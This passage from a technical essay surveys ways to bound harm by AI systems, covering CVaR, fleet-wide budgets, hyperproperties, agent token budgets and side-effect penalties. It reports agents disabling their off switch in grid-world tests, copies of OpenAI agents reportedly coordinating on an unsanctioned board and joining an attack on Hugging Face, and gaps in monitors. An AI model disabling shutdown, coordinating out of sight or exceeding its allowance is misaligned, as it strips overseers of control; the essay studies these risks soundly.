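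Godbout and Durand show that, in general, no single policy is optimal for every starting risk level, although the method was supposed to produce one. In a three-action version of their example, the best action in the critical state differs for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, even though the risk level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level.

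### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

A sound alternative was already available in 2011. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, reduce the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. For a total without discounting, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold z and add the remaining amount, z minus the cost so far, to the state.
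2. At the end of the run, charge the system only for the cost above z.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected charge by ordinary dynamic programming.
4. Do this for every z and choose the one with the lowest value of z plus the expected charge divided by α.

The method chooses both the policy and z to minimize the same expression, so it doesn't matter which is chosen first. It does matter in the method of Chow and colleagues, which mixes a maximum with a minimum. The first method, which is sound, correctly gives 0 for the fragile orders.

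As with budgets, tracking the remaining amount makes the state larger. If costs are whole numbers and the total can't exceed 1,000, thresholds from 0 to 1,000 are enough, and the remaining amount can take 2,001 values between −1,000 and 1,000. One pass of dynamic programming covers all thresholds, because each threshold is a different starting value for the remaining amount. The faulty method was attractive because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the range of remaining amounts grows with the highest possible total.

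### When CVaR is easy to compute

Some quantities do not require a running total. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) study long-run averages and rewards that depend only on which target state a run reaches first. For a single quantity, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets limits on the expected value, the VaR and the CVaR together. With several quantities, the problem is NP-hard even if all the limits are on CVaR.

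A policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet limits on both expected value and CVaR. In one example from the literature, a safe action earns 5, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the owner wants an expected value of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2, meaning that the worst 5 percent of runs must earn at least 2 on average. Neither action is enough alone, because the safe one has an expected value of only 5 and the risky one has a CVaR of 0. A policy that takes the safe action with probability ¾ and the risky one with probability ¼ meets both requirements, with an expected value of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5.

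Randomizing can also make the tail worse. Over the worst 20 percent of runs, each action alone has a CVaR of 5, but choosing between them by coin toss gives a CVaR of only 3.75. If the only limit is on the CVaR of one quantity of this kind, a policy without randomness or memory is enough.

The result on long-run averages is of little use against rare harm. A system that causes rare harm can have a long-run average of 0.01 with probability 1, so the CVaR of that average is also 0.01, the same as for the steady run. To tell the two apart, a designer needs the CVaR of a total over a finite number of steps.

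### Choosing the fraction

The CVaR of rare harm over 1,000 steps depends heavily on α:

| Worst fraction of runs | CVaR of rare harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 110 |
| 1% | 148 |
| 0.1% | 216 |

When the fraction is 100 percent, CVaR is the expected total. As the fraction approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst total that has positive probability, here 100,000 units, and a limit on CVaR becomes a budget that every run must meet. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe 10, 5 and 1 percent as the usual choices in finance, but that convention does not justify using them for injuries.

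A CVaR limit that looks strict can still permit an enormous accident if the accident is rare enough. A system that does 5.5 million units of harm in one run out of a million, and none in the others, has a CVaR of 110 for the worst 5 percent, the same as rare harm. An owner who can't accept such an accident also needs a budget.

### Estimating the tail

A developer without a model can estimate CVaR from test runs, but the estimate averages only the worst ones. With 100 runs and a fraction of 5 percent, that means five runs.

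Large, rare accidents make this worse. Suppose rare harm also has a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of a disaster with a loss of a million units. The true CVaR for the worst 5 percent rises from 110 to about 310. In 10,000 test runs, there is a 90 percent chance that no disaster occurs, and the estimate will then be close to 110. If one does occur, the estimate jumps to about 2,100. Testing will therefore probably underestimate the CVaR by about two thirds.

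A model can replace some of the testing, but only for accidents that it includes. As Godbout and Durand explain, CVaR is also the highest expected cost that can result from changing the probabilities of runs, if none may rise by more than a factor of 1/α. For the worst 5 percent, this factor is 20. So if the model understates no run's probability by more than a factor of 20, the true expected cost is no higher than the calculated CVaR. CVaR offers no protection against a disaster to which the model assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. Some models learned from logs assign zero probability to disasters that can happen.

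### From one run to a deployment

The CVaR of a single run stays the same however many runs the owner starts. If the robot completes 1,000 runs of rare harm, each with 1,000 steps, the expected total harm is 10,000 units. If accidents are independent, the average total over the worst 5 percent of such deployments is only about 12,000, because runs with less harm than expected largely offset runs with more. If the same fault affects all the runs at once, that average can be as high as 110,000.

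It can't be higher than that, because the CVaR of a sum is never greater than the sum of the CVaRs, here 1,000 × 110. VaR lacks this property. A lecture at Lehigh University gives the example of two bonds that cost $100 each and independently become worthless with probability 4 percent. For the worst 5 percent of outcomes, each bond has a VaR of zero, but the two together have a VaR of $100, since the chance that at least one fails is almost 8 percent. An owner who checked the VaR of each run separately could therefore find no risk in any of them and still face a substantial risk overall. The CVaR is $80 for each bond and about $103 for the pair, which is below the sum of $160.

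## Limits shared by many copies of one system

Ordinary budgets have the same problem as value-at-risk when an owner checks runs one at a time. If 10,000 copies of the warehouse robot each keep to a damage budget of 1, together they can still do 10,000 units of damage. A budget for one run doesn't limit the number of runs. This matters more for software agents than for robots, because a user can start another copy of a program in seconds.

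The table shows what happens if 10,000 copies start at the same time, follow the same test run, and share a budget of 10,000 units.

| Test run | Harm by the whole fleet | First step that the shared budget forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 units at every step | 100 |
| Early burst | 10,000 units at each of the first 1,000 steps | 1 |
| Late burst | 10,000 units at each of steps 10,000 to 10,999 | 10,001 |
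| Thinning | 10,000 units at steps 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on | 1 |
| Rare harm | 100 units per step on average | 0, if all copies act at once |

If each copy had a separate budget of 100, the steady robots could work until step 10,000, and the fleet would do a million units of harm. If harm is rare instead of steady, the fleet could exceed the shared budget at the first step, because all 10,000 copies could have a 100-unit accident at the same time. To guarantee that the shared budget is never exceeded, at most 100 copies can act at once.

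### Properties of sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set T of all runs it can produce. A property of single runs is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T is in P. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable systems, each described by its set of runs, and the system satisfies it if T is one of the sets in H.

"Hyperproperties" gives the example of a one-second limit on a server's mean response time over all its runs. Suppose a server has two possible runs, one in which every request takes 0.2 seconds and one in which every request takes 1.6 seconds. The mean is 0.9 seconds, so the server meets the limit. If a condition on single runs could express the limit, both runs would have to satisfy it. But then a server with only the slow run would also satisfy it, even though its mean is 1.6 seconds. No condition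 on single runs can therefore express the limit. Similarly, a limit on a fleet's average harm depends on all the copies together, so a fleet that meets the limit may break it when the owner switches off the most careful copies.

Clarkson and Schneider also extend the notion of safety. A hyperproperty is a *safety hyperproperty* if every violation can be detected from a finite number of run prefixes, whatever other runs the system has. The limit on mean response time doesn't qualify, because further runs with many quick answers could always bring the mean down. A limit on the fleet's total harm is a safety hyperproperty if harm is never negative, because once the harm logged by some copies exceeds the limit, no other copy can reduce the total.

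If costs are whole numbers and the limit is B, at most B + 1 logs are enough to prove a violation, since each log with a nonzero cost adds at least one unit to the total. If costs can be arbitrarily small and the number of copies has no bound, no fixed number of logs is always enough. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example of a secret split into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it. Each run may reveal one share without harm, but k runs that reveal different shares together reveal the secret.

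They prove that if k prefixes are always enough to refute a hyperproperty, it can be verified with an ordinary safety check on k copies of the system running side by side. This may be impractical. For a robot with 1,000 states and a limit of 100 units, the combined model of 101 copies has 1,000¹⁰¹ = 10³⁰³ states.

The definition treats a fleet's behavior as a set of runs, and a set contains each element only once. If 10,000 copies do exactly the same thing, their set of runs has a single element. To count the runs separately, the designer has to add each copy's number to its states.

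### The fleet as one system

A fleet can be modeled as one large system whose state lists the states of all the copies. This system has one joint run, and each step adds the sum of the copies' amounts to a running total. The shared limit is then an ordinary limit on that total. Clarkson and Schneider use the same construction to argue that hyperproperties can also express requirements on sets of systems.

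For total harm, the reply is correct, but it assumes that someone can describe or observe the joint run. Model checking needs an upper limit on the number of copies, because otherwise the joint model is infinite. Copies that start later can begin in an "off" state. Even with a limit, the model can be huge. If each of 10,000 robots is idle, working or broken, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Since the robots are identical, a checker can instead store how many are in each state, which leaves about 50 million combinations.

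Monitoring works for any number of copies, because a monitor only has to keep a running total. But every copy has to log its contribution to that total in a shared record. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't keep such a record, because anyone can then run copies without reporting them.

### Counting runs

The joint run isn't enough when a limit depends on what the system could have done. Whether an answer reveals a secret, for example, depends on what the answer would have been if the secret had been different. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, study limits on the number of runs that stand in a certain relation. To limit a leak to c bits, they require that

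for every run π, the runs with the same public input as π have at most 2ᶜ different outputs.

(This assumes a deterministic program and a secret whose possible values are all equally likely.)

Such a limit can hold for each copy but fail for all the copies together. Suppose each copy of a program answers one yes-or-no question about a four-digit PIN, so it leaks at most one bit. If 14 copies each reveal a different binary digit of the PIN, their answers together identify it, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. To rule this out, the designer has to apply the limit to all the copies together.

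HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can refer to several runs at once, can also express the limit, but only by comparing 2ᶜ + 1 runs. For ten bits, the standard algorithm would have to build 1,025 copies of the model side by side, and its running time grows exponentially with that number. For lower limits, such as a rule that every output must be compatible with at least n secrets, the running time grows doubly exponentially. Finkbeiner and colleagues count the runs instead of comparing them all. Their algorithm's memory use grows only with the logarithm of the limit and polynomially with the size of the model. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) extends the approach to models with parameters such as the size of an array.

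### Worst, best and expected values over all runs

Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Language Automata*, assign a number to a whole system instead of counting its runs. They do this in three stages:

1. A weighted automaton reads the record of a run and computes a value, such as the long-run average cost.
2. If the automaton is nondeterministic, so that a record allows several readings, it combines their values into one.
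3. A *language aggregator* combines the values of all the records the system can produce, for example by taking the highest, the lowest or the expected value.

In one of their examples, each time a server is on, it is then off for a strictly shorter time. Its lowest possible long-run uptime is 50 percent, which it reaches if it is on for 1 step, then on for 2 and off for 1, then on for 3 and off for 2, and so on. No run that eventually repeats itself has an uptime as low as 50 percent, so an algorithm can't find the worst case just by comparing loops.

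Whether an algorithm can compute the final value for a finite model depends on how the second and third stages fit together:

| Readings of one record | All records | Long-run average | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest | highest | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| lowest | highest | undecidable | open |
| highest or lowest | expected | undecidable | open |
| expected | highest or lowest | undecidable | open |
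| expected | expected | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Swapping "highest" and "lowest" throughout gives the same results. A cautious designer who measures harm wants the highest value at both stages, which is an easy case. A deterministic automaton has only one reading of each record, so every row becomes easy.

Henzinger and colleagues also define an "almost worst" value, which excludes any value that only finitely many runs have. It is unsuitable for a limit on harm because it can exclude the worst run.

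None of these aggregators adds up the harm of a fleet. A designer can multiply the expected harm of one run by the number of copies to get the fleet's expected harm, or multiply the worst-case harm of one run by the same number to get an upper bound. The actual total may be far above the expected harm and far below the upper bound. To limit the actual total, the owner still needs a budget on the joint run.

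### Fixed shares and shared counters

The simplest way to enforce that budget is to give each copy a fixed share. If the shares add up to at most B and every copy keeps to its own, the total can't exceed B, and the copies never have to communicate. The disadvantage is that much of the budget can go unused. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots has a budget of 10,000 units, or 1 per robot. If 100 of them handle fragile goods and need 50 units each, while the rest need none, the fleet needs only half its budget. Yet the 100 robots have to stop after 1 unit each, when the fleet has used only 1 percent of its budget.

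With a shared counter, each copy asks a central program before it acts, and these 100 robots would get everything they need. But the counter has to handle simultaneous requests. If 10,000 copies all read that 1 unit is left and each then uses it, the fleet exceeds its budget by 9,999 units. To prevent this, the counter has to check and reserve in one indivisible operation:

1. The copy reports the highest possible cost of its next action.
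2. If this amount fits into what is left, the counter reserves it. If not, it refuses the request.
3. After the action, the copy reports the actual cost, and the counter releases the rest.

This keeps the total within the budget, but every copy has to wait for an answer and stop if it loses its connection. If a copy crashes before it reports, the counter must keep the reservation, because the harm may have occurred.

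The counter can also allocate the budget in small blocks, which the copies use without contacting the counter again. With blocks of 0.1 units, 10,000 copies hold at most 1,000 unused units, or 10 percent of the budget.

A copy that can start other copies must give them shares of its own allowance. Otherwise each new copy adds to the total budget, just as each new session does when every session has its own budget.

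### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, combine fixed shares with a common pool. They cite a case in which two AI agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contracts specify what an agent receives and delivers, which tools it may use, and how much time and how many resources it may consume. The central *conservation rule* requires for each resource, such as tokens or web searches, that

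c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

where cⱼ is the amount that agent j consumes. The coordinator can divide B equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to the agents' requests. It usually holds back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve, and unused shares return to the pool. With 100,000 tokens, a reserve of 10,000 and three equal shares, each agent gets 30,000. If the first finishes after 12,000, the pool grows to 28,000.

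Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents, which gathered information, analyzed it and wrote a report. They report no violations in 50 trials, meaning that the shares the coordinator handed out never added up to more than the total. In one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

The monitor receives a language model call's token count only when the call returns, so it can block the next call but can't keep the current one from exceeding the limit. In this experiment the shares could add up to 100,000 tokens. If the other agents had used 60,000, the team would have reached 116,000, and even a 15 percent reserve would not have covered the excess. The monitor could avoid this by checking each call's maximum possible token use before the call, as TokenOps does.

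In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With limits, average token use fell by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate also fell, from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens, a maximum of three rounds instead of six, and prompts that showed how much budget was left. Since they used far less than 50,000 tokens on average, the lower round limit and the prompts probably account for most of the reduction.

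### Budgets checked before the start

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the shares before the first call to a language model. The program examines the whole plan of which agent delegates to which. Each agent's own consumption plus the shares it gives to others must fit into its budget. The check takes time proportional to the number of agents and delegations. If it succeeds and every agent keeps to its share, total consumption stays within the first agent's budget, because this limit holds at each level of the plan. Retries draw on the same budget.

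In one example, a coordinator has 500,000 tokens and gives three agents a total of 160,000. Budgets also cover iterations, tool calls, time, retries and handoffs. The agents together receive all 30 of the coordinator's iterations and all 100 of its tool calls, so the guarantee holds only if the coordinator uses no iterations or tool calls itself.

An early check rejects a bad plan before it uses any resources, but it can't ensure that an agent keeps to its share. The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount, but the amount varies for calls to a language model. Also, before each step, the published algorithm checks only whether a budget is already used up, not whether the next step fits within what is left. An agent with one token left could therefore start a call that uses thousands, as in the trial by Ye and Tan.

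For random costs, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that the expected total stays within the budget. They add a bound on overruns. With 50 steps of at most 6,000 tokens each, the probability of exceeding the budget by t tokens is at most

exp(−2t² / (50 · 6,000²)).

They call this probability vanishingly small, but they calculate it for an overrun as large as the entire budget. For a budget of 100,000 tokens, an overrun of another 100,000 has a probability of at most 0.0015 percent. For an overrun of 10,000, the bound is 89 percent, which is too weak to be useful. If there is a maximum number of tokens each step can use, reserving that number in advance is simpler and prevents overruns altogether.

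Practical evidence is also limited. Talluri and colleagues tested their system on a simplified substitute for a standard programming benchmark. The substitute included only five tasks that required several agents to work in sequence.

### Why copies fail together

Copies of one system share a policy, including its mistakes. If the robot misjudges wet floors, a rainy day can cause accidents throughout the fleet. A faulty update reaches every copy, and an attacker who finds an instruction that misleads one copy can send the same instruction to the rest.

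Suppose 10,000 robots all follow the rare harm run. If their accidents are independent, the fleet has one accident per step on average, and it has ten or more in the same step only about once in nine million steps. If instead the accidents have a common cause, which occurs with probability 0.0001 per step and affects every robot, each robot still follows rare harm exactly, so tests of single robots can't distinguish the two fleets. The fleet's expected harm is also still 100 units per step, but about once in 10,000 steps all the robots have an accident at once and do a million units of harm. The union bound limits the probability that at least one accident happens, but not the number of accidents.

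Copies that can communicate may also coordinate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Common causes also reduce the advantage of a shared counter over fixed shares, which is that copies needing little leave more of the budget for copies needing a lot. If all copies need more at once, each gets on average no more than its fixed share. The counter also receives the most simultaneous requests then, so errors in handling them do the most damage.

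The rule that reserves budget for the worst harm each action could cause remains valid, because it doesn't assume that accidents are independent. With a budget of 10,000, it lets at most 100 of the rare-harm robots act at once, so the total stays within budget even if a common cause makes them all have accidents together. However, the fleet then works at 1 percent of its speed or less. An owner who lets all 10,000 robots act because on average only one has an accident per step is assuming that the accidents are independent.

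The similarity of the copies can also help the owner. If one robot has a new kind of accident, the owner can pause the others before they get into the same situation. This works only if the robots don't all reach that situation at once, so it is safer to try a new version on a few robots first.

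## Limits on total change to the environment

A budget, even one shared by a whole fleet, covers only the kinds of harm its designer listed. Researchers who study *side effects*, the unnecessary changes a system makes to its surroundings while doing a task, try to avoid needing such a list. They use a distance called an *impact measure* to limit how much the system changes the world, instead of counting harms.

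Let sₜ be the state at step t, s′ₜ a *baseline* state to compare it with, and d the distance between them. The limit is

d(sₜ, s′ₜ) ≤ L for every step t.

Most papers turn the distance into a penalty instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β · d from the task reward at every step, where β is a weight the designer chooses. They object that strict limits are too inflexible. A ban on irreversible change would stop a robot from breaking a vase in its path, but also from breaking eggs for an omelette. With the right β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. However, a penalty does not guarantee a limit on total change, because a large enough reward outweighs it.

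### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of baseline:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the state in which the system began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the system had done nothing from the start.
- The *step-by-step* baseline, which researchers call stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in now if the system had done nothing at its latest step.

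Suppose the warehouse robot pushes a shelf 0.5 centimetres closer to a fire exit at every step, and the limit is 1 centimetre. If nothing else moves the shelf, its distance from both the starting-state and inaction baselines exceeds the limit after the third push and reaches 500 centimetres after 1,000. The step-by-step baseline already includes all the earlier pushes, so the shelf's distance from it never exceeds 0.5 centimetres, and the robot can block the exit without breaking the limit.

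Turning the limit into a penalty doesn't solve this. The penalties add up over the pushes, but so do the rewards, so the robot keeps pushing if each push earns more than 0.5β.

The next table treats each unit of harm in the test runs as a unit of lasting change and assumes that nothing else changes.

| Test run | Largest distance from the starting state | Largest step-by-step distance |
|---|---|---|
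| Steady | no limit | 0.01 |
| Early burst | 1,000 | 1 |
| Late burst | 1,000 | 1 |
| Thinning | no limit | 1 |
| Rare harm | no limit | 100 |

Here a limit on the step-by-step distance works like a per-step rule, and a limit on the distance from the starting state works like a budget, but only if the robot can't repair things. Repairs reduce the distance from the start, so the robot could break 100 crates, replace them and break 100 more without that distance ever exceeding 100. A blocked exit also stops counting as soon as the robot clears it.

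### Natural change and undone work

The starting-state baseline also counts changes that the system didn't cause. If staff unload 300 crates from a lorry, a robot with a limit of 100 moved crates exceeds it even if the robot does nothing. A penalty then gives the system a reason to prevent such changes, and Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*. In one of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. The agent took the dish off the belt when the penalty used a starting-state baseline with either of the two more refined distances described below. It left the dish alone under the inaction and step-by-step baselines, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

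The inaction baseline has a different flaw, called *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so every step the vase stays intact after that counts as a deviation. With several of the distances, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A strict limit would have a similar effect. If each rescued vase counts as one unit, a robot with a limit of 100 would have to break one of the first hundred before it could rescue another.

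The step-by-step baseline counts the rescue only once, at the step where it happens, and the agent left the vase in safety. But counting each change only at its own step is also why the baseline misses the moving shelf. A designer could set a budget for the sum of the step-by-step distances. With a budget of 100 centimetres, the robot would have to stop after 200 pushes. The lorry would not count against the budget, and the robot would add to the sum if it undid its own work. Useful changes would also use up the budget, so the designer would have to decide how much change the task needs.

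### Relative reachability

The distance needs a definition as well. One candidate is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, but this *unreachability* takes its highest value after any irreversible action, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* asks instead how many states the system has cut off. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y, so R is 0 if y is out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues define

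d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum covers all states x and |S| is their number.

Suppose a room's state depends only on whether each of its two vases is intact or broken. All four states are reachable while both vases are intact. If the robot breaks one vase, only two states remain reachable, so with γ = 1 the distance is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, only one state remains reachable, and the distance is 0.75.

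In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it in any direction was irreversible, but pushing it into a corner made more states unreachable. Agents with an unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with a relative reachability penalty took a longer path to avoid doing so.

The measure is still a poor count of damage. If the room has many vases, breaking k of them gives a distance of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that has broken nine vases therefore has little reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which a system could learn from human feedback. The exact measure also compares all pairs of states, or 10¹⁸ pairs for a model with a billion states, so it is impractical beyond small grid worlds, as they acknowledge.

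### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward that the agent could earn under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

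Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

For example, suppose doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals with values of 10 and 30, and an action changes them to 8 and 34. The penalty is 2 + 4 = 6 and the scale is 40. With λ = 0.67, the method deducts about 0.1 from the reward.

The idea is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designer intended but didn't specify. The method also penalizes gains in ability, because disabling its off switch would make an agent better able to pursue almost any goal.

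Turner and colleagues tested variants of the method in five small grid worlds:

| Method | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet reach person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, step-by-step baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
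| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The full method used 30 random auxiliary functions, and five were enough in the test with the box. The successful version had a perfect model of its world and looked several steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off switch. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, so it can do nothing at the first and still disable it at the second. For an auxiliary goal that rewards staying switched on, with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is therefore worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down.

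A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and disturbing green cells counted as a side effect. One learned auxiliary function was enough to reduce the damage compared with an agent trained without a penalty:

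| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent simply penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state did less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed on its own, but it usually earned no reward in the last task. The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Even in the best result, more than a quarter of the damage remained, so the experiments show a reduction in side effects but don't establish a limit on them.

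The weight λ is hard to set. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ became too large. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that the range of good values may be so narrow that a designer lowering λ goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

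### When doing nothing is a poor reference

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the step-by-step baseline is always a crash, so a robot driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A policy of following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define a suitable policy for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. This comparison would work for the car if a human could respond in time.

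A distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. No value of λ corrects this. The designer has to specify which waste is harmful, and that is part of the list that impact measures were meant to replace.

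### Effects that come later

A step-by-step baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it breaks regardless of what the agent does at that step, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. To catch such effects, researchers use a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two predictions.

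Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that good predictions aren't always enough to prevent side effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, because once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default. The budget for summed changes has the same weakness, and saving the vase may even use up some of that budget.

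The 2020 paper therefore returns to the inaction baseline, which rewards the agent for closing the door. Its method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those it could also have completed had it done nothing. The paper proves that this gives the agent no reason to interfere in deterministic environments. To prevent harmful offsetting, it proposes rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

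In tests, the exact version of the method avoided all side effects in three worlds but ran out of memory on a larger puzzle. On that puzzle, a neural network that approximated the method reduced side effects from three per attempt to about one.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still build on these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the step-by-step baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse. That kind of penalty failed to protect the off switch in the 2019 grid worlds, so it needs a separate safeguard for shutdown.

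*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the full state. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's expectations. If the agent believes that its off switch works with probability 0.95 before an action and 0.90 after it, that part of the penalty is 0.05. In the single-step version, the world by definition stays exactly as it is when the agent does nothing, so natural change counts against the agent again. Nayebi also ranks low impact above the task reward, using weights so large that no task reward can outweigh a sufficiently large impact. This answers the objection that a penalty guarantees nothing, but the proof depends on bounded task rewards and on how accurately the agent has learned each part of its objective.

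In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticize the original AUP for offering no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on how often violations occur. Their method adjusts λ after each observed loss and guarantees a limit on the average loss, but harm can still accumulate at the permitted rate.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, not those of other people. For example, a robot with a key could lock a worker in a storeroom and receive almost no penalty, because it can unlock the door at any time.

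### What a monitor can check

A limit on the distance at every step is a safety property if an observer can calculate the distance from the record. With the starting-state baseline, the observer only needs to record the first state and measure the current one. The other two baselines are states that never occur, so the observer has to calculate them with a world model.

The inaction baseline needs a more accurate model, because the monitor has to predict every step since the start. If the model is wrong by up to 0.1 centimetres per step and the errors add up, the predicted position of the shelf may be off by a metre after 1,000 steps. The step-by-step baseline restarts from the observed state at each step, so its error stays within 0.1 centimetres. But if the designer adds up the step-by-step distances, the errors can add up too.

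Some environments are so sensitive that any action changes almost everything later on. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty on change then either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions. But the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives an example in which this comparison misses damage caused by a robot. A person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. If the robot keeps the person out but breaks the vase itself 10 percent of the time, the probability of a broken vase is unchanged. It is better to compare the robot's effect with what this particular person would have done on this occasion. A simulation can replay the occasion to find that out, but a monitor in a real building can't observe it.

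Delayed harm is the hardest kind for a monitor to catch. Suppose the robot loosens a bolt, and the shelf collapses 10,000 steps later. If the model doesn't predict the collapse, all three baselines show almost no change until it happens. The starting-state and inaction baselines then show the damage, but too late to prevent it. The step-by-step baseline never shows it, because the shelf would have collapsed even if the robot had done nothing at that step.

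## Caps and rate limits in environmental law, and their use for AI

Environmental law also limits change to the surroundings, but lawmakers name the substances in advance and engineers measure them. A *cap* limits the total amount released by all sources. A *rate limit* limits the amount released per hour, day or year. An *intensity limit* limits the amount released per unit of output, such as a megawatt-hour of electricity. Each form leaves something unlimited, and lawmakers have dealt with these gaps for decades.

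### Three American rules

The US Acid Rain Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run since 1995, caps sulfur dioxide emissions from fossil-fuel power plants. EPA's *Progress Report* gives the final cap as 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half of what the power sector emitted in 1980. Each *allowance* permits a plant to emit one ton, and plants can buy and sell them. After each year, EPA checks whether every plant holds enough allowances to cover its emissions. *2021 Power Sector Programs* (EPA, 2023) reports full compliance for 2021 and emissions of 936,000 tons, about a tenth of the cap. By then, the cap no longer constrained the plants as a group.

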